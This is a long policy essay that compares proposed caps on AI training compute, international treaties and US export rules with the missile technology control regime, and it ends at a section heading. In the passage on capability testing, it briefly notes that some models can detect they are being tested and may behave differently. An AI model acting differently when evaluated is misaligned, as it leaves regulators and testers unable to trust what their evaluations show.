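*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, performing 10²⁴ operations in the same time would require 1,600 chips, and 10²⁶ would require 160,000.

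### One consortium above the line

The plainest version of the idea is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would ban all other training runs above a set size.

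The proposal has two thresholds. Developers would have to report any run above the lower "Frontier Threshold", and national authorities would monitor and audit it. Governments would prohibit runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" by default. Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest requiring cloud-computing companies to block any customer's run that reaches 10²⁴ operations, so this is in effect the line for the ban.

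Cloud companies would do much of the enforcement, because they already track how much computing their customers use. Member countries would check on one another and could keep a directory of AI chips. They would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside the agreement or broke it. Category I likewise covers more than the finished product.

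The consortium could cross the line, but it would first try to match existing models using designs it could prove safe, and would stop if it failed. Other developers could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. Every member country would share in the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, which gives governments a reason to join. The MTCR offers no such reward, since no partner is entitled to another's technology.

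Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre might progress more slowly than many competing groups, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They do not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

The proposal would lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Under a related draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review whether to change the threshold. *Taking control* (2023) combines the consortium with a global cap, arguing that the cap would let the consortium do its research without racing anyone. The MTCR's partners also usually meet every year, but they have never moved their threshold.

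### Proposals that halt development

Later proposals focus more on stopping dangerous development than on choosing who may continue it. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. It would limit AI systems that improve themselves, license developers, and require a reasoned case that a system is safe before anyone deploys it. New international institutions would then keep rivalry between states from breaking down these restrictions.

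In the plan's last phase, researchers would work towards powerful AI under human control, partly by developing a "metrology of intelligence", a science of measuring how capable an AI system is. Missile negotiators already had kilograms and kilometres as units, though they argued for years about how to apply them.

Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations until development could go ahead safely. Hausenloy and his co-authors had suggested the same limit. Authorities would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The drafters chose 10²² partly so that hobbyists training small models would not cross it by accident.

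The draft also sets a separate limit for existing models. Developers have published the weights of many of these, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The draft accepts that nobody can stop people from using such "open-weight" models, but it would ban anyone from giving an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training. The MTCR has no equivalent rule for modified missiles.

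In another respect the draft is far stricter than the missile regime. The MTCR exempts basic scientific research, but the draft would restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let people build dangerous models without crossing the line.

The essay Keep the Future Human gives a much higher example, 10²⁷ operations for training, and adds a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running a finished model. It also counts training compute more broadly. If one model writes the training data for another, the operations it performed count towards the new model's total, unless a person has significantly changed the data. This is a little like the MTCR's containment rule, under which a rocket takes on the category of the motor inside it. The essay calls for international prohibitions because a developer can generally get round a local ban by moving.

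*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses on how to enforce such a limit. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training above a critical threshold. Governments could withhold the hardware through licences, export controls and other supply-chain checks, or require controls in data centres that let only authorised operators run large clusters.

The suggested limits on new training runs differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations. The Livermore Laboratory's figures for an early warhead's weight differed by only a factor of about two, but it was estimating a kind of device that already existed. The people proposing AI limits have to guess how much computing would produce a system that nobody has built. They also rely on training compute as a measure of capability, and it is only a rough one.

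### Lines that bring duties and lines that prohibit

A threshold for AI may forbid a developer's work or merely require the developer to report it. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they use the same units.

| Source | Line that brings extra duties | Line that prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | "Frontier Threshold": monitoring, reports and audits | 10²⁴ operations, for everyone except the consortium |
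| The MIRI draft | 10²² operations: monitoring | 10²⁴ for new models; 10²³ for further training of existing ones |
| Keep the Future Human | | 10²⁷ for training; 10²⁰ per second for running a model |
| MTCR, for comparison | Category II: case-by-case review of exports | Category I: strong presumption against exports |

Governments can set a reporting line low, because a developer who crosses it loses some time and privacy but can carry on. A misplaced prohibition does much more harm, because it stops useful work if set too low and leaves dangerous systems legal if set too high. The MIRI draft's two lines partly address this problem, since governments monitoring work between 10²² and 10²⁴ would see what developers can do just below the ban.

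According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, US President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June 2026 requiring a framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. The framework's reviews are voluntary, so it prohibits nothing. It exempted open-weight models, although officials said they were considering whether to include them.

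### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest legal counterpart to Category I is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American regulation issued in the last days of the Biden administration and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Like the MTCR, it restricted exports but not what companies could build at home. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

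The rule required a licence to export the weights of "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, to any country if their training had used 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials would presume against most applications, but the detailed provisions set a presumption of approval for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The rule's introduction omits this exception and describes the presumption of denial as covering every application.

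Companies headquartered in those 18 places or the United States would often not have needed a licence. If they met the rule's security conditions, they could have held the weights anywhere except Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China and Russia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for a presumption of denial: a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do, and it is difficult to stop the weights from spreading once someone has copied them. Someone who steals a missile, by contrast, cannot send copies of it around the world.

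The bureau chose 10²⁶ operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so it thought controls on them would be ineffective. The MTCR's founders had left out crewed aircraft partly for the same reason. The bureau also expected the next generation of models, at about 10²⁶, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. A global ban at 10²⁴ would have to cover models that, by the bureau's account, were already widespread in early 2025.

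Open-weight models were exempt. None was then known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and the bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Developers could also give an open model up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, 200 times the limit in the MIRI draft, and in some cases more, without bringing it under the rule.

The exemption also allowed the threshold to rise automatically. The rule did not cover a closed model if its training took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best open-weight model. The bureau wanted to stop controlling any capability that had already become public, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Under MAGIC, by contrast, the threshold would fall as techniques improved, because Hausenloy and his co-authors want to keep a given level of capability out of general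 use.

| | Category I | The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it | Seven governments, by agreement | The United States alone |
| Threshold | 500 kg over 300 km | 10²⁶ training operations |
| Exports to friendly countries | Strong presumption of denial, even for partners | Presumption of approval for 18 allies |
| Information already public | Exempt | Exempt, including open-weight models |
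| Use without possession | A country may buy a satellite launch | A customer may use the model over the internet |
| Changes to the threshold | Only by consensus | Rises with the best open-weight model |

The largest difference is the treatment of allies. All but Taiwan of the 18 on the list belong to the MTCR, but about half of the regime's partners were not on the list, including India, Poland and Switzerland. The rule therefore gave selected allies roughly the presumption of approval that Tom Karako later proposed for missiles, and treated other friendly countries more like those without close ties.

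The same regulation limited exports of the chips needed for training. It gave most countries a quota and let approved data-centre operators have more. The bureau set the operators' limits so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

It also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies trained abroad, if they had used advanced chips made with American technology. This was an attempt to solve the problem of outside suppliers by law, where the missile regime relied on diplomacy and sanctions. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's client briefing, called the scope "breathtaking" and said it was unclear whether foreign developers would even learn of the claim, let alone comply.

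Gibson Dunn expected the Trump administration to keep enough of the Diffusion Rule that companies should start preparing. Instead, the administration announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. The rule shows how officials would write a Category I for AI models, but because it was never enforced, it provides no evidence about how well one would work.

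### The rule that replaced it

The formal rescission came in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule focuses on chips and the computing power they supply. It uses "super intelligence" throughout, but only because a presidential order has substituted that term for "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The term does not refer here to the far more capable systems that the MIRI draft would ban.

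The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule mainly targets remote access to advanced chips. American controls already required a licence to ship these chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as aligning the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments.

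An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence too, and those that did so before the rule have 90 days to get one. Officials review applications case by case. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use, is exempt.

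The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the required reports are made. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also makes it harder for chip factories to assume that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

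In the missile regime's terms, the United States has moved from something like Category I to something closer to Category II. The Diffusion Rule set a threshold for the amount of computing that had gone into a model, with a presumption against most exports above it. Under the remote-access control, exports are reviewed case by case, based on who will use the chips. That suits a government worried mainly about China, but it is not designed to keep any level of AI capability from the world as a whole, as a reserved category would be.

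### Comparisons with the missile regime

Explicit comparisons between AI controls and the MTCR are hard to find, and proposals to restrict advanced AI mostly draw on other precedents. Hausenloy and his co-authors point to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, as projects that keep rare equipment in one place. Miotti and Wasil borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which, unlike the MTCR, are legally binding and have inspectors. The MIRI draft discusses the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

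In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) present case studies of export controls and of agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons and biosecurity. They examine each agreement's purpose, powers, governance and instances of non-compliance to draw lessons for AI.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, who has also studied missile controls on space companies, examines how far existing export controls cover AI. They cover a model as "technology" only if it is necessary for a listed item to perform as specified, and as software if its developer specially designed or modified it for such an item. A model trained to steer a particular missile could therefore need a licence, but a general-purpose model usually would not. Catch-all controls could still apply if the buyer wanted the model for WMD or their delivery.

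Brockmann finds that governments interpret these tests differently and have not agreed which military uses of AI deserve the strictest treatment. He suggests that they publish clearer guidance and add specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the control lists. He advises against trying to cover every widely useful model, because that would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

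## Can an AI threshold survive trade-offs?

A limit on training compute controls only one source of an AI system's capability. A developer can also run the model for longer, improve the training method, use better data or connect the model to tools. A compute threshold therefore resembles the range limit that South Korea kept after its payload limit ended in 2017. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these trade-offs weaken a compute threshold but don't make it useless, because the most capable models still need a lot of training compute. They also suggest that a fixed threshold goes out of date within a few years.

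### Five inputs instead of two

A missile designer trades payload against range. An AI system's capability depends on at least five inputs.

| Input | What it means | Does a limit on training compute cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Yes |
| Inference compute | Operations used when the trained model runs | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How much capability a developer gets from each training operation | No |
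| Data | The amount and quality of the training material, including text written by stronger models | Only the operations spent learning from it |
| Tools | Search engines, reference documents, software the model can operate | No |

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, every existing threshold regime attaches duties to training compute but not to inference compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals with numerical limits, two of which would also prohibit computing above a set speed.

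### Running a model for longer

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which lets it break the problem into steps and correct its mistakes. The longer it works, the more tokens (words or pieces of words) it produces and the more inference compute it uses. Its answers improve with longer work up to a point, so a model with less training can match a better-trained one by working longer.

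In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, studied several techniques for trading between training and inference compute. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, was that each technique could reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of ten. Saving that much training compute required 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

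The exchange between training and inference compute became far more important when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord describes how a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. Most of the proposed thresholds would not cover such a model. Ord expects people to use extra inference compute this way first for a small number of important tasks. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon, for instance, needs good answers to a few questions and can use a lot of compute on each.

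Ord does not conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference compute, and the gains often level off after inference compute grows by a few orders of magnitude.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked these claims against published test results. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. A tenfold reduction in training compute therefore required about 14 times as many tokens. The study reports this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its own token counts give 14. The increase in compute used to answer the questions may be smaller still, since models with less training are usually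 smaller and perform fewer operations per token.

If that exchange rate held across the whole range, Ord's example would take about 3,000 times as much inference compute, less than the 10,000 times he allows. But in every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute generally scored higher at the same inference budget.

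Extra inference may also help smaller models least on the hardest tasks, which matter most for a reserved category. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained more.

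This evidence is limited because most figures for the training compute of closed models are estimates, and Ruiloba Portilla did not study systems that generate many answers and keep the best. The number of tokens a model can make good use of has also grown over time on most of the tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. In a few years, a small company may be able to afford an amount of inference that only a large one can afford today.

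### Learning from stronger models

Better data lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. The developer can remove duplicates, select the most useful examples or train a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model (distillation). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers usually leave the teacher's compute out of the smaller model's total.

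Distillation helps a developer catch up with existing models but, as Epoch AI points out, does not by itself take anyone beyond them. A consortium that alone could train above the line would have to be careful about how it shared its models, because if the public could question them freely, developers below the line could train on the answers. Sharing finished scientific discoveries, as Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest, would give away less.

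A model might also teach its own successor. Ord describes a loop with three steps:

1. A developer gives a model extra inference compute, so that it performs better than usual.
2. The developer trains a new model to perform that well without the extra compute.
3. The developer repeats the process with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned this way. After 40 days its playing strength was 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which the best human players score slightly above 3,000. It scored 3,055 even without searching through possible moves. Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so the program's improvement could always be measured, but many tasks for language models lack such a check. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no laboratory had publicly shown the loop working for language models. Ruiloba Portilla found that cheaper inference and smaller models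 had since created the conditions for it, but that public data could not show whether companies were using it.

A well-drafted rule could count much of this compute. According to Ord, inference that a developer uses during training already counts as training compute under the EU's AI Act, and Keep the Future Human proposes a similar rule.

### Post-training and tools

After the main training run, or pre-training, developers refine a model in post-training, where a reasoning model learns to use its extra time well. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models performed as if they had received about ten times more training compute, according to estimates Epoch AI collected.

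OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how post-training can upset a ranking by compute. Its final training run used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* described this as temporary and predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it learned how to scale up post-training. A model's ranking also depends on which compute officials count. xAI reportedly used about as much compute to post-train Grok 4 as to pre-train it, so a rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half the total.

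Tools can add capability with little or no training. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) points out that a model connected to a search engine can use information newer than its training data, and that a user can give some models whole books to consult. She warns that this could matter for biological and cyber risks, where a user may supply sensitive material that the model never saw in training. Recent measurements of what tools alone contribute are hard to find. A 2023 estimate of improvements made after pre-training, including but not limited to tools, found that a single one usually raised performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would.

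These factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. A reasoning model's tenfold gain, for example, depends partly on the extra tokens it uses.

### How quickly a threshold drifts

Better algorithms, data and post-training all reduce the training compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

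where C₀ is the number of operations required at the start.

Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, 4.5 halvings in three years would cut the requirement about 23-fold. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations would then take about 4.4 × 10²⁴.

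Most newer estimates are higher. In February 2026 Epoch AI put the rate at about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites the older research, which puts the rate at two to six times a year.

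| Yearly fall in the compute required | Basis | Fall over three years | What took 10²⁶ operations then takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's and MIRI's ranges | 8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8-fold | Halving every eight months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1,000-fold | 10²³ |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 8,000-fold | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10²⁰ |

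At the chip speed given in the MIRI draft treaty, 10²⁶ operations would occupy 160,000 H100 chips for a week. On Epoch AI's best guess, a developer could reach the same capability three years later with 160 of the same chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also finds that each dollar buys 49 per cent more AI chip performance every year, which would cut the cost by a further factor of about 3.3 over three years.

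These rates are very uncertain. Tadepalli noted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) that published estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. Many researchers choose a level of capability and record how little compute each new model needs to reach it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method to check a more elaborate statistical estimate. But companies often keep their training compute secret, few models closely match any one level, and tests become too easy within a few years.

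Developers also differ in how much compute they need to reach the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found differences of up to 61-fold. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ much more in capability than two rockets with the same amount of fuel differ in performance.

### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

Some of the measured progress may depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If other improvements also help mainly at large scale, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would slow the drift. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the claim about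 large models depends on extrapolating the trend by several orders of magnitude.

A cap may not be enough, for two reasons. First, researchers can discover a method on small machines even if it helps most on large ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading models and found that developers could have made half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight H100 chips. Second, the compute needed to reach a given capability can fall. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs, but it also finds that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. A reserved category would have to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, which becomes harder as efficiency improves below the frontier,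 even if the frontier does not advance.

The drift could also accelerate if AI systems take over the research. Tadepalli modelled this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty in the result. The model does not include the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold progress back, and a strict cap would create that shortage.

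A government can respond by lowering the threshold, but then it has to monitor smaller groups of chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that regulating compute would probably become impossible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model. This is why the MIRI draft would restrict research as well.

A fixed number also causes the opposite problem for rules that impose duties without prohibiting anything. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators could then spend their time on models that had become ordinary, while a newer, more efficient model with the same abilities stayed below the threshold.

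### An inherent-capability rule for AI

The missile regime dealt with the trade-off between range and payload by classifying each missile by what it could do at any payload, whatever its maker declared. The equivalent for AI would be to judge a system by the most it can do under any use that the rules and its design allow. A developer could not then keep a model below the threshold by describing it as a customer-service assistant or by testing it only with short answers.

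Such a rule would need test conditions like the full fuel tank and windless atmosphere in the MTCR's Annex. Testers would have to give the model as many tokens as it could usefully use, the best available tools and instructions, and any further training the rules permitted. They would also have to decide which limits were real. If a company runs a model on its own servers and caps how many tokens it can use to reason, customers cannot remove the cap, so it should count as a real limit, like a smaller fuel tank. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the cap, so it should no longer count. The same model could therefore have a higher inherent capability once someone published or stole its weights.

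American officials disagreed over whether to judge the M-11 missile only by what it could do as built or also by what it could do after modification. Further training raises the same question about AI models, because almost any model could become much more capable with enough of it. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ operations on further training at least gives testers a stopping point. They could ask what a model might do after that much training, but they would have to carry out the training or estimate its effect to find out.

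A missile engineer can calculate range before launch from the mass of the fuel, the structure and the payload. AI has no comparable equation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest equivalent. It uses the results of about 7,000 model versions on six tests to estimate the best score that models could reach with each amount of pre-training compute. When estimates based on older models were checked against newer ones, the error was below 2 per cent on four of the six tests, but in mathematics the best attainable score kept rising.

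This is useful for planning but is much weaker than the rocket equation. It summarises how past models performed, so a new method can make it wrong, as happened in mathematics. It also predicts scores on public tests, which may be a poor guide to whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Hooker notes that researchers can often predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but that particular abilities appear much less regularly.

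Regulators would therefore have to test systems after training, and tests can miss abilities. A tester may give the model too few tokens, choose poor instructions or lack a tool that somebody builds a month later. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The calculation for a missile is not biased towards underestimation in this way, because it estimates the most the missile can do.

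### The case for a compute line

The main advantage of compute is that a developer has to plan it before training begins, so an authority can refuse permission for a run that would cross the line, even though it cannot yet test the model. The number of operations is also the same on any hardware, as Hooker accepts, and a cloud company can estimate it without seeing the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls compute a good basis for regulating AI through its inputs, but warns that better hardware and software will make it less effective over time.

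Timing matters most for a prohibition because once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other governments may never be able to confirm that every copy is gone. Barnett points out that the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running a copy only a few, so preventing its creation is easier than controlling its use.

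### Hooker's case against it

Hooker argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When her essay appeared in July 2024, a US executive order set the threshold for extra scrutiny of models at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10²⁵. She objected that neither the US nor the EU had justified its number. In the Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security later gave reasons for choosing 10²⁶, but they depended on which models were already available in early 2025 and would not have stayed valid for long.

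She also observes that small models increasingly outperform large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 per cent. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons are good evidence of drift but weaker evidence against compute as a measure, because they compare newer models with older ones. Parameter count also doesn't measure compute, since a developer can train a small model on far more data. Among models of the same period, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable.

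Her objections about counting are harder to answer with data, but governments can answer them with definitions. Some systems contain several specialised networks and use only a few of them for each answer, and others pass a task through a chain of separate models. The laws she examined did not specify which networks' or models' operations to add up. The missile regime had the same difficulty with brackets, decoys and parachutes, and its partners eventually wrote lists of what counts as payload. Governments could write similar lists for AI, though they would need to revise them more often.

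A single threshold also applies equally to different kinds of models. The US executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. According to Hooker, one model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing more dangerous than its predecessors. But a general model with some biological abilities could fall under the much higher general threshold. The number of operations does not directly measure a model's danger, just as the 500-kilogram threshold does not measure what a warhead contains.

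Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one. Regulators would combine several measures into an index of risk and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses a relative definition, under which a system is at the frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. Both definitions suit audits because they direct a limited number of inspectors to the most capable systems, but they would work poorly as prohibitions. A rule that reserved the top tenth of models would ban some models even if all were safe, and as the best models improved, it would allow everyone else to build systems it had banned a few years earlier.

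### Three designs compared

A government could draw its line by compute, by capability, or by compute with capability tests as a second check.

| | Compute line | Capability line | Compute line backed by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before training | During or after training | Before training, and again once there is a model to test |
| Main gap | Capable models with small training runs | Abilities that testers fail to find | Small models that nobody selects for testing |
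| Needless restrictions | Large but harmless models | Few, if the tests measure the right abilities | Large but harmless models |
| Upkeep | Lower the number as efficiency improves | Renew the tests as models and tools improve | Both |

A capability line comes closest to what governments care about. It suits decisions about release, when testers have a model to examine. It comes too late to be the only barrier to building dangerous systems, because a model must exist before its developer can find that it has crossed the line. Testing during training would reduce this problem, but the tests could still miss dangerous capabilities.

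*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, calls the argument over which kind of threshold is better "misguided" and favours using capability thresholds to supplement compute thresholds. It also suggests measuring "effective compute", which multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the methods used. In principle, this would correct for drift. But an authority would need to know a developer's methods and how much each one helps, and the published estimates of efficiency are not precise enough for that.

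The EU already has a version of the combined design, although it imposes duties and does not prohibit training. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations faces extra requirements, and the EU's AI Office can also designate a model based on its capabilities. The accompanying code of practice tells developers to take inference compute into account. Ord considers a lower compute threshold for models post-trained to use a lot of inference, but warns that this would complicate a simple rule.

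Tests should probably be able to bring a model below the compute line into the reserved category, but not to take a larger model out. The MTCR's intent test works this way, since it can add a reason to refuse a missile but cannot exempt a large one. The asymmetry makes more sense for AI than it did for missiles, because failing to find a dangerous ability is much weaker evidence than finding one. The drawback is that some large, harmless models would stay off limits, as large surveillance drones did.

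An AI threshold would depend as much on who runs the tests as on what they measure. The missile regime's partners agreed on a definition of range in 2002 but left each exporter to apply it to its own products. If each government tested its own companies' models, it could give them too few tokens or weak tools and truthfully report a score that understates what they can do.

The combined design also needs a way to choose which smaller models to test. Under the MIRI draft, authorities could select them from the runs they monitor, which use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²² in two years, and after that developers could reach it without being monitored. If efficiency only doubles each year, this drop will take between six and seven years.

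## Would a near-prohibition hold for frontier AI?

The missile regime suggests a simple argument for reserving frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, for one international body:

1. Category I kept a dangerous capability in few hands.
2. It did this with a clear line and a default of refusal.
3. Governments could give frontier AI a clear line and a default of refusal too.
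4. A reserved category for frontier AI could therefore work.

Researchers often draw lessons for AI from agreements on other dual-use technologies. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents, because they create legal obligations and have inspectors. The MTCR has neither, so its record shows how much a threshold and a default of refusing exports can achieve without them.

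### How well do the premises fit missiles?

Category I achieved less than the argument assumes. It probably delayed several missile programmes and helped to end a few, but governments that still wanted missiles, such as North Korea's, got them. A reserved category that only delayed other developers might still be worth having if the consortium used the time to make its own systems safe.

Other conditions helped Category I's threshold and default of refusal work. CSIS credits Western dominance of the technology, a focus on a few buyers, and the urgency created by the link between missiles and nuclear weapons.

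These conditions hold only partly for AI. American and allied companies dominate advanced chip production, but Chinese companies also build strong models. Governments have not agreed that frontier AI is as dangerous as a nuclear missile. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt development.

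Governments could draw a clear line for AI by counting training operations, although they would have to keep lowering it.

### Banning exports and banning development

Because the MTCR's Guidelines limit only exports, restraint has cost partners some sales but none of their own weapons.

A reserved category would require much more. The United States would have to stop Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from training larger models at home, and China would have to stop its own companies. The MIRI draft concedes that its version would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

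Past limits on missile development are closer precedents than Category I. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. According to the MIRI draft, it allowed 13 years of inspections at sites that had made such missiles. Inspectors could monitor the exits continuously, weigh the larger vehicles that left and X-ray some of them.

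CSIS reports that Russia proposed ending the treaty in 2007 and probably began violating it soon afterwards. The treaty ended in 2019. Its inspections had expired by about 2001, so this history suggests that a ban needs inspections for as long as it lasts, but it doesn't show that an inspected ban would fail. It also suggests that a ban comes under strain once a member decides it needs the banned weapons. The American limits on South Korea's missiles came under similar strain as the North Korean threat grew, and the two governments abolished them in 2021.

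A ban on AI development would also make members more suspicious of each other. A country that stops developing AI while a rival secretly continues could lose its security, whereas a missile exporter that refuses a sale while a partner cheats loses a contract. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. A reserved category for AI would probably need inspectors, although the MTCR has managed without them for nearly forty years.

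### Copied models and hidden training

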